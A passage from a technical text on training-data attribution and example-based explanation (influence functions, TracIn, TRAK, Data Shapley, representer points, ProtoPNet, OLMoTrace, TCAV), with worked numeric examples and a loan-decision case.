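The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how strongly that example affects the parameters. This gradient is zero for an example that the model fits perfectly, but it can be large for an outlier or a mislabelled record. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move in response. They move far in directions that the training data barely constrain, and very little in directions that would sharply raise the loss on other examples. The gradient of the output shows whether this movement affects the decision under study.

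The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because their loss has many low points and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so analysts add a small constant to its diagonal, a correction called *damping*.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each output they want to explain, they approximate the product of *H*⁻¹ and the output's gradient, using calculations that each take about as long as an ordinary gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example to get all *n* scores.

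The meaning of a positive influence score varies between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which studies text classifiers, a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Koh and Liang's main formula gives the change in loss when a training example gets more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score.

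### A case worked by hand

Suppose we fit *y* = *θx* to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with a loss of ½(*θx* − *y*)² for each. The *θ* that minimizes the total loss is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 23/14, or 1.643. The model predicts 3.286 at *x* = 2.

We need three numbers to estimate the influence of (3, 6) on this prediction. The gradient of its loss is (*θx* − *y*)*x* = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of *x*², or 14/3. The prediction is 2*θ*, so its gradient is 2. The estimate is ⅓ × 2 × 3/14 × (−3.214) = −0.459. If we remove the point and refit, *θ* falls to 1 and the prediction to 2, a change of −1.286.

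The estimate for (1, 1) is much closer. Removing that point raises *θ* by 0.049, and the influence function predicts 0.046.

| Removed point | Leverage | Estimated change at *x* = 2 | Actual change at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.092 | 0.099 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.367 | 0.514 |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | −0.459 | −1.286 |

The *leverage* of a point explains the gap. In this model, it is the point's *x*² divided by the sum of *x*² over all points, which is the share of the Hessian that comes from that point. The influence function uses the original Hessian, which still includes (3, 6). That point contributes 9 of the 14 in the sum of *x*², so removing it leaves 5, and *θ* moves 14/5 = 2.8 times as far as the estimate. For least squares in general, the actual change equals the estimate divided by (1 − leverage).

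The loss here is convex and we minimised it exactly, so the error comes only from treating the deletion of an example as a tiny change in its weight. In ordinary linear regression, leverages sum to the number of parameters, so they are small on average when examples far outnumber parameters. A single unusual record can still have high leverage.

### Early tests and uses

Koh and Liang compared their influence estimates with the results of retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the two matched closely for the 500 most influential images. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images, although each retraining run started from the trained parameters, not from scratch.

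Another test used a model trained on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission. Before training, the researchers removed 20 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. Its coefficient for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger ones. But for one misclassified child, each of the four children left in the training data had an influence score 30 to 40 times the next highest.

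A training example can strongly influence a decision without resembling the input. In a classifier of dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. Koh and Liang also used influence to choose imperceptible changes to training images. They reversed the network's prediction for 335 of 591 correctly classified test images by altering one training image for each.

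### TracIn, datamodels, TRAK and Data Shapley

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, look at what an example did during training, instead of what would happen without it. A training step on example *z* moves the parameters by −*η*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), where *η* is the step size. The loss on another case *z*′ then falls by about *η* times the product of the two gradients. Their method, TracIn, adds these products up over *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training:

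TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σₜ *ηₜ* ∇*L*(*z*, *θₜ*) · ∇*L*(*z*′, *θₜ*)

For example, suppose we train *y* = *θx* from *θ* = 0 with a step size of 0.01, and the first step uses (3, 6). The case to explain has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 2. The gradients are −18 and −4, so the formula predicts that the loss on this case will fall by 0.72. It actually falls by 0.655, from 2 to 1.345. At the final *θ* of 23/14, the gradients are −3.214 and 2.571, so another step on (3, 6) would raise the loss. An analyst who used only the last checkpoint would call (3, 6) harmful, although it helped at the start.

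The checkpoint formula assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) says that the exact version of TracIn requires training on one example at a time, which is far too slow in practice. TracIn doesn't show what would happen if an example were missing from the training data, because other examples might have taught the model the same thing.

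Another approach is to retrain many times. *Datamodels* (2022) trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and records each model's output for the input under study. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does for parts of an input, and uses the weights as scores for the training examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its predictions for new subsets almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset, but this accuracy requires many training runs.

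*TRAK* (2023) reduces that computation by treating the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values. Each example's gradient then serves as its features in a regression, so a formula like the influence function applies. TRAK shortens the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve their dot products, and averages the results over several models. It has worked on image classifiers and language models such as BERT. It requires a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

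Data Shapley, proposed by Ghorbani and Zou, applies the Shapley formula to training examples instead of columns. In the three-point case, if the prediction is 0 before any training, the Shapley values for the prediction at *x* = 2 are 0.60 for (1, 1), 0.39 for (2, 2) and 2.29 for (3, 6). They add up to the full model's prediction, 3.286. In leave-one-out retraining, removing (1, 1) slightly raises the prediction, but its Shapley value is positive because it lifts the prediction from 0 to 2 when it is the first point added. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the exact calculation as infeasible, so users have to estimate the values by sampling.

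| Method | What the score measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Effect of removing one example | One training run per example |
| Influence function | Effect of a tiny change in weight, scaled up to removal | One inverse-Hessian calculation per output, one gradient per example |
| TracIn | Effect of the training steps that used the example | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
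| Datamodels | Average effect over random subsets | One training run per subset |
| TRAK | Effect of removal in a linear approximation | Several trained models, one gradient per example and model |
| Data Shapley | Average contribution over all subsets | Up to 2ⁿ training runs |

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers often compare these methods by the *linear datamodelling score*, which *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share of examples, and trains a model on each one. The attribution method then predicts each model's output, usually by adding up the scores of the examples. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

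A high score does not guarantee accurate estimates of the size of each change. The influence estimates for the three points rank the three possible removals correctly, so they score a perfect 1, even though the estimate for (3, 6) is only about a third of the actual change. The test also removes examples at random, whereas someone explaining a decision usually cares about the few at the top of the list.

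*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes another kind of test, which checks whether a method ranks known supporting texts first. This suits someone looking for the source of a fact, but a training text, like a passage in a prompt, can support a statement without causing the model to make it.

### Fragility in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the early success on a small network did not carry over to many others. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a table of flower measurements. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also worse for deeper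 networks.

The Hessian was exact for these networks, so the approximations that large models require cannot be the whole explanation. Basu and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss, which increased with depth and made the straight-line estimate less accurate. They measured each correlation on one poorly fitted test case and the top sixth of the training examples. The results varied considerably with the choice of test case. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the results of retraining were noisy.

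### What the estimate does answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates often disagree with retraining, but argue that they accurately answer a different question. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different low point from retraining that starts at the trained parameters.
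- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three usually accounted for most of the disagreement. In the three-point model, unfinished training alone can mislead. If training stopped at *θ* = 1.2, removing (1, 1) and retraining to the end would raise *θ* by 0.492, but finishing the training with the point still in the data would raise it by 0.443.

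Bae and colleagues therefore define the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the result of adjusting the trained model to raise its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. If we start from *θ* = 1.2 and omit the penalty on parameter changes, removing (1, 1) in this way raises *θ* by 0.0154, compared with the influence estimate of 0.0143.

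They then removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three ways of measuring the effect of each removal.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
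| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance, but the match with the PBRF is clearly better in every row. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. It is less suitable for telling an applicant whether the lender would have refused her if it had never held a certain record, because the PBRF describes an existing model adjusted to fit that record less well, not a model trained without it.

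### Randomness in training

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that this noise explains some of the apparent failures of influence functions. Suppose that removing a record shifts an applicant's average score by 0.01, while scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the lender compared one run with the record to one run without it, even a perfect estimate of the average shift would look wrong. To detect the shift at two standard errors, the lender would need about 800 runs with the record and 800 without it.

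One proposal is to ask how an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another hardly moved the average but greatly increased the spread. For a lender that refuses applicants who score above 55, the spread can matter as much as the average. If an applicant's scores across training runs follow a bell curve around 50, a standard deviation of 2 leads to refusal in less than 1% of runs, and a standard deviation of 10 in about 31%.

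Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. They start from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. They prove that if training converges fast enough to a local minimum, its result approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. For a model that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 90% late in training.

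Ilyas and Engstrom instead remove the randomness. Their method, MAGIC, fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data to estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different training examples. It works backwards through the training steps to calculate the exact rate at which the output changes with each example's weight.

In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had a linear datamodelling score of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because methods such as TRAK average over several models and do not aim to predict the result of one fixed training run.

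Explaining one output with MAGIC takes about three to five times as long as training the model, which took 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC, a version of influence functions with an approximate Hessian, were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output. But MAGIC repeats nearly all of its work for each new output, while the other two take hardly any longer, so they become faster when there are many decisions to explain.

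MAGIC removes the error in calculating the rate of change, but it still assumes that the output changes in a straight line. For the three-point model, the exact rate gives the same poor estimate as before, −0.459, for removing (3, 6). In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. One way to achieve this is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out anything the model learned in those steps.

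### Groups and duplicates

A single record in a large dataset rarely has much effect on a model's decision. Suppose the lender fits the loan formula to 400 past borrowers, 100 for each combination of income and debt. Nobody defaulted in the group with neither low income nor high debt, while 10 defaulted in the group with low income alone, 20 in the group with high debt alone and 60 in the group with both. If a default counts as 100 and a repayment as 0, least squares on *L*, *D* and *LD* gives exactly *r* = 10*L* + 20*D* + 30*LD*.

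Removing one of the 60 defaulters who had both a low income and high debt lowers the applicant's score from 60 to 59.6, and the influence function predicts the same change. All 60 have equal influence, so any list of the "top five" would be arbitrary. The records in the other three groups have no influence on her score.

If the lender removes 12 of these defaulters, 48 defaults remain among 88 borrowers, and her score falls to 54.5, which is low enough for approval. But the 12 influence estimates add up to a fall of only 4.8, to 55.2, which would still mean refusal. The sum is too small because it doesn't account for the weight that the remaining records gain with each removal. Bae and colleagues found the same kind of error in neural networks, where the straight-line approximation became sharply worse as they removed more examples.

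Removing one copy of a duplicated training record understates the record's importance, just as occluding one of several duplicate parts of an input does. If the three-point data contain (3, 6) twice, the prediction at *x* = 2 is 3.565. Removing one copy lowers it by only 0.280, because the other copy is still there. Removing both lowers it by 1.565. Near-copies, such as a news report that appears on many websites, cause the same problem. The analyst can avoid it by grouping the copies and removing each group together.

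### Language models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. In larger models, the most influential texts tended to be related to the prompt in meaning, while in smaller models they were more likely to share only its words. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt.

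Retraining a model of that size for each text is impractical, so these findings depend on the estimates. Grosse and colleagues estimated the PBRF rather than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

Later work cast doubt on such estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found poor performance in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, had converged. More fundamentally, they object that a change in parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and turns to the PBRF instead.

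MAGIC's results suggest that the approximations cause much of the difficulty. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on examples of instructions and responses. They then predicted what its loss on exam questions would be if it were trained without a random 1% of those examples. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The test covered only the fine-tuning data, so it does not show that MAGIC can trace an answer to the far larger body of text used in the model's original training.

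Identifying influential examples also doesn't necessarily show how to change the model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting examples in language models. An earlier attempt to alter influential examples, rather than delete or reweight them, worked reliably only in image models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting a selected set of examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses.

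*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* changes the model and observes the loss on the training data, rather than changing the data and observing the output. It adjusts the model in two opposite directions, computes the loss on each training example under both adjusted models, and ranks the examples by how much the loss differs. This avoids retraining for every example, but it measures how an existing model responds to adjustment, which differs from the effect of training without the example.

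### Checks before naming a training example

The best check is to remove the highest-ranked examples together, retrain and see whether the output changes as predicted. The analyst should also retrain after removing the same number of random examples, preferably with the same labels as the highest-ranked ones. In the loan data, removing 12 random defaulters from the applicant's group has the same effect as removing the 12 highest-ranked, which shows that the ranking within the group carries no information. If the model is too large to retrain, the analyst can repeat only the fine-tuning, but the result applies only to the fine-tuning data.

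Both experiments need several random seeds, and the report should give the average change and its spread across them. For a deployed model, the best comparison reuses the model's original seed and data order, if the developer recorded them.

The analyst should also compute rankings for several unrelated inputs. If the same few records head the list for every applicant, they may well affect the model, but they do not explain why it refused this applicant. In the three-point model, (3, 6) comes first whatever the value of *x*, because the model has only one parameter and every prediction depends on it in the same way. Large models can produce a similar pattern for another reason. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* reports that outliers with very large gradients receive exaggerated scores. Dividing each score by the length of the training example's gradient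 reduces this effect, but the result no longer estimates what would happen if the example were removed.

Someone who tries several methods can pick the one that supports a claim they already wanted to make. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk and adds that any single type of method may give an incomplete view. An auditor can guard against selective reporting by requiring the developer to choose the methods before seeing any rankings and to report the results of all of them.

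## Explaining a decision by similar examples

A lender could also answer the refused applicant by showing her a past borrower with the same income and debt who defaulted. She might take this to mean that the borrower's case resembles hers, or that the borrower's record helped cause her refusal. The lender needs different evidence for each claim.

Among the 400 past borrowers in the loan example, the 100 with both a low income and high debt match the applicant in every column, so similarity can't rank one above another. But removing one of the 60 who defaulted slightly lowers her score, while removing one of the 40 who repaid raises it from 60 to 60.6. If the lender shows her only a defaulter, she won't learn that 40 equally similar people repaid. An example can also influence a decision without resembling the case being decided, as when photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise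 a fish.

### Nearest neighbours in activation space

Similarity matching makes only the first claim. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run every training example through the model and save its activation at that layer.
3. Do the same for the input under study.
4. Show the training examples whose activations are closest to the input's, with their labels.

Comparing the model's activations makes the explanation depend on the model. Comparing raw pixels would find the same neighbours for every model, including an untrained one.

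The choice of distance can change which training example is selected. Suppose a layer has two units, the input's activation is (1, 1), and three training examples have activations (1, 0.5), (3, 3) and (9, 0). Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance, selects (1, 0.5). Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it selects (3, 3). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and it selects (9, 0), mainly because 9 is large.

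*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 similarity measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. Some measures compared inputs or activations, while others compared the gradients of the loss on each example. The first test was the randomisation test from the work on saliency maps, which a measure fails if it ranks the training examples similarly for a trained and a random network. The second checked whether the top-ranked training example had the label that the model predicted for the input. For the third, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the input. The last two columns give the average share of inputs that passed.

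| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
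| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The dot products and influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large activations or gradients ranked first for many unrelated inputs. Cosine similarity removes this effect. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests.

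The near-perfect score of gradient cosine similarity on the class test is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient of the loss depends on the training example's label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that this measure equals the cosine similarity between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two prediction errors. With two classes, the second factor is 1 for training examples with the predicted label and −1 for all others. If the inputs are positive numbers, the top example has the predicted label regardless of the model's weights.

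The class and subclass tests measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. If a model called a cat an animal because of something that cats and frogs share, a frog would be the more faithful example, even though Hanawa and colleagues argue that users would distrust such a model.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, combine similarity with a measure of how much each training example shaped the last layer. Their method splits the model's score for a class into one contribution per training example:

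score = Σ *αᵢ* (*fᵢ* · *f*), with *αᵢ* = −(1/(2*λn*)) × ∂*Lᵢ*/∂*sᵢ*

Here *f* and *fᵢ* are the last hidden layer's activations for the input and for training example *i*, *sᵢ* is the model's score for that example, *Lᵢ* is its loss, and *n* is the number of examples. The formula requires a penalty of *λ* times the squared weights of the last layer. It also requires training to have reached a point where the gradients of the average loss and the penalty with respect to those weights cancel. The weights then equal the sum of *αᵢfᵢ* over the training examples, and multiplying that sum by *f* gives the formula.

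The training examples' contributions add up to the prediction, but an example's contribution can differ from how much the prediction changes when we remove that example and refit the model. For example, if we fit *y* = *θx* to the three points from the previous section, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with *λ* = 1.5, the best *θ* is exactly 1. The model fits the first two points perfectly, so their *α* is 0, while (3, 6) has an *α* of 1/3. At *x* = 2, (3, 6) contributes 1/3 × 3 × 2 = 2, which is the whole prediction. If we remove it and refit with the other terms unchanged, the prediction falls to 0.71 rather than to 0, because the other two points now determine *θ*.

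In a deep network, the formula also leaves out how training examples shaped the earlier layers. Madsen and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which use the whole model. If developers trained a model without the penalty, the analyst must first refit its last layer to reproduce the original outputs. Yeh and colleagues did this in about 7 seconds for a model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each explanation then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

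Negative contributions identify training examples that count against a class. Yeh and colleagues studied a classifier that mislabelled 15 of 181 antelope photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest evidence against "antelope". These images showed antelopes beside larger animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". They plausibly contributed to the errors, and retraining without them would test this. If they rank as highly for the antelopes that the model labelled correctly, they would not explain the errors.

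### Prototype networks

Nearest neighbours and representer points explain a model after training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, instead built the comparison with examples into the model. Their image classifier, ProtoPNet, computes a grid of activations, usually 7 × 7, and compares each cell with a set of learned *prototypes*. In a model for 200 species of bird, each species has ten prototypes. The similarity between a cell and a prototype is

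log[(*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)]

where *d* is the Euclidean distance between them and *ε* is a small constant. Each prototype keeps only its highest similarity in the grid, and a weighted sum of these values gives the score for each species.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that every image has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that people can look at the prototype. The third refits the final weights.

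One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. In the first stage of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. With those weights, the two prototypes together add 3.954 − 0.72 = 3.23 to the clay-coloured sparrow's score and 1.447 − 1.98 = −0.53 to the Brewer's sparrow's score. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes.

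ProtoPNet's similarity scores determine its answer, whereas neighbours that an analyst finds afterwards do not. But a person who looks at the two image patches still has to guess what made the network score them as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this guess can be wrong, because the network can give a high score to patches that look different to a person and a low score to patches that look alike.

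In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. Before the change, the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. With the noise added, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity, and still classified the species correctly. They show examples from three networks but do not report how often the attack succeeds, and ordinary photographs do not contain noise designed for this purpose.

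The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as might happen if the images came from different sources. When they replaced compressed test images with the originals, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped, although the two versions looked alike. The networks had learned to use traces of compression as a shortcut. The explanations still showed one bird's head beside another, with no sign that compression mattered. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

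*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds detail to *ProtoPNet*'s explanations of similarity by scoring each prototype on five visual characteristics, including hue and shape. These scores would help a viewer who assumed the network had matched the shape of a head when it had matched the colour, but they cover only the characteristics that someone thought to include.

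### How readers fill in the missing reason

Jacovi and colleagues argue that the problem arises because an example doesn't show which shared property mattered or how the model represents it, so the reader has to fill in both. They take the tiger that explained why a classifier called a cat a carnivore and use it again to explain why the classifier wrongly calls a lion a non-carnivore. The reader now looks for a difference instead of a similarity, and may conclude that the classifier got the lion wrong because the lion has no stripes.

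Readers can also disagree about what the similar example shows. Some will take the tiger as another instance of the model's behaviour, while others will think the model would have answered differently without it in the training data. This analysis is conceptual and not based on an experiment with users, but it leads to the recommendation that readers should be able to test their guesses on new inputs. If the classifier calls a zebra a carnivore, the theory that it relies on stripes becomes more likely.

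A neighbour with the same label is reassuring even when the reader cannot tell from it whether the model's reason was good or bad. In the loan data, low income and a flagged postal area always coincide, so the same 100 borrowers would match the applicant whether the model used her income or her address. To find out which it used, the lender has to run the model on a case that has only one of the two.

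### Matching a language model's words

For a language model, an analyst can search the training text for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

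1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
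5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The second step favours long or unusual phrases. For three tokens that each make up 1% of the text, the product of the frequencies is one in a million. For two tokens that each make up 0.01%, it is one in 100 million, so the shorter phrase ranks higher.

The search is fast because an index stores every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries. Looking up the answer's text from any token onward finds the longest match starting at that token. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

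When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace displayed training documents containing the same words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. They suggest using the tool for fact-checking by opening the source and judging its context and reliability. Context matters because a page that quotes a false claim to refute it would also match.

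The lack of a match does not show that an answer is original either, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code with renamed variables and functions. It used *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the true source always comes first and one half if it always comes second. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method, HST. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many files shared. OLMoTrace did better on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a new name. The experiments were preliminary, and renaming is particularly hard for a tool that looks for exact matches.

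### Tracing a fact to its source

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced *fact tracing*, the task of finding the training examples from which a model learned a particular fact. To know in advance which examples these were, the researchers looked for facts that a model could not produce, fine-tuned it on sentences containing them, and kept the facts it could produce afterwards.

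BM25, which never uses the model, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78 on these facts. Similarity between activations reached at most 0.64, and TracIn, the gradient method from the previous section, reached at most 0.62. The comparison favoured these two methods, because they ranked only a few hundred candidates that always included the correct sentences. One likely reason for their lower scores is that the model had already partly learned many of the facts, so there was little left to detect from the gradients.

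The order reversed when Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts and varied the wording, so that the same entity could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity", for example. TracIn scored 1.00, activation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. Text search therefore succeeds partly because questions and sources share wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25 became much less accurate after paraphrasing. For a statement about a website network with more than 100 million visitors, one of BM25's top results was about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units.

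Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the comparison to a model with eight billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its original training text. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients by cosine similarity after several corrections, one of which reduces the weight of patterns common to all the questions. They measured how well each method found passages that stated each of 5,415 facts. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

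BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338. But one extra training step on TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability for the fact by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than sentences already known to state the fact. This test suits gradient-based methods such as TrackStar, and it does not show what would have happened if a passage had been missing from the start of training.

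Many of TrackStar's top passages supported an answer indirectly. For the statement that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which suggests the model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Others were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing retrieved for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, but the gap remained in the largest model.

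Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that their test had marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the answer key gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "comedian", and the model answered "actor".

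## Testing whether a named concept matters

A reader shown a similar example has to guess which shared property mattered. An analyst who already suspects a property, such as stripes in photographs of zebras, can test it directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It requires white-box access to the model but no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's labels.

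### The TCAV procedure

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures per concept.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the model and save the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, to tell the two sets apart.
4. Take the classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, as the concept vector. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept's side.
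5. For each image of the class under study, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activation, then its dot product with the concept vector. The result is the *directional derivative*, the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves in the concept's direction.
6. Divide the number of positive derivatives by the number of images. This share is the TCAV score.
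7. Repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose that a layer has two units, the concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and we have five photographs of zebras.

| Image | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
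| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. But the third image's derivative is −0.2, so moving its activation towards "striped" would lower the zebra score. An explanation of a single decision should therefore give the derivative for that image, because the class's TCAV score can suggest the wrong direction, as it does here.

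The TCAV score also depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. If the third gradient were (−20, 10), the derivative for that image would be −4 and the average over the five images would fall from 0.26 to −0.5, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that analysts could use a measure that includes size. In a layer where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, every image has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, however weak the concept's effect.

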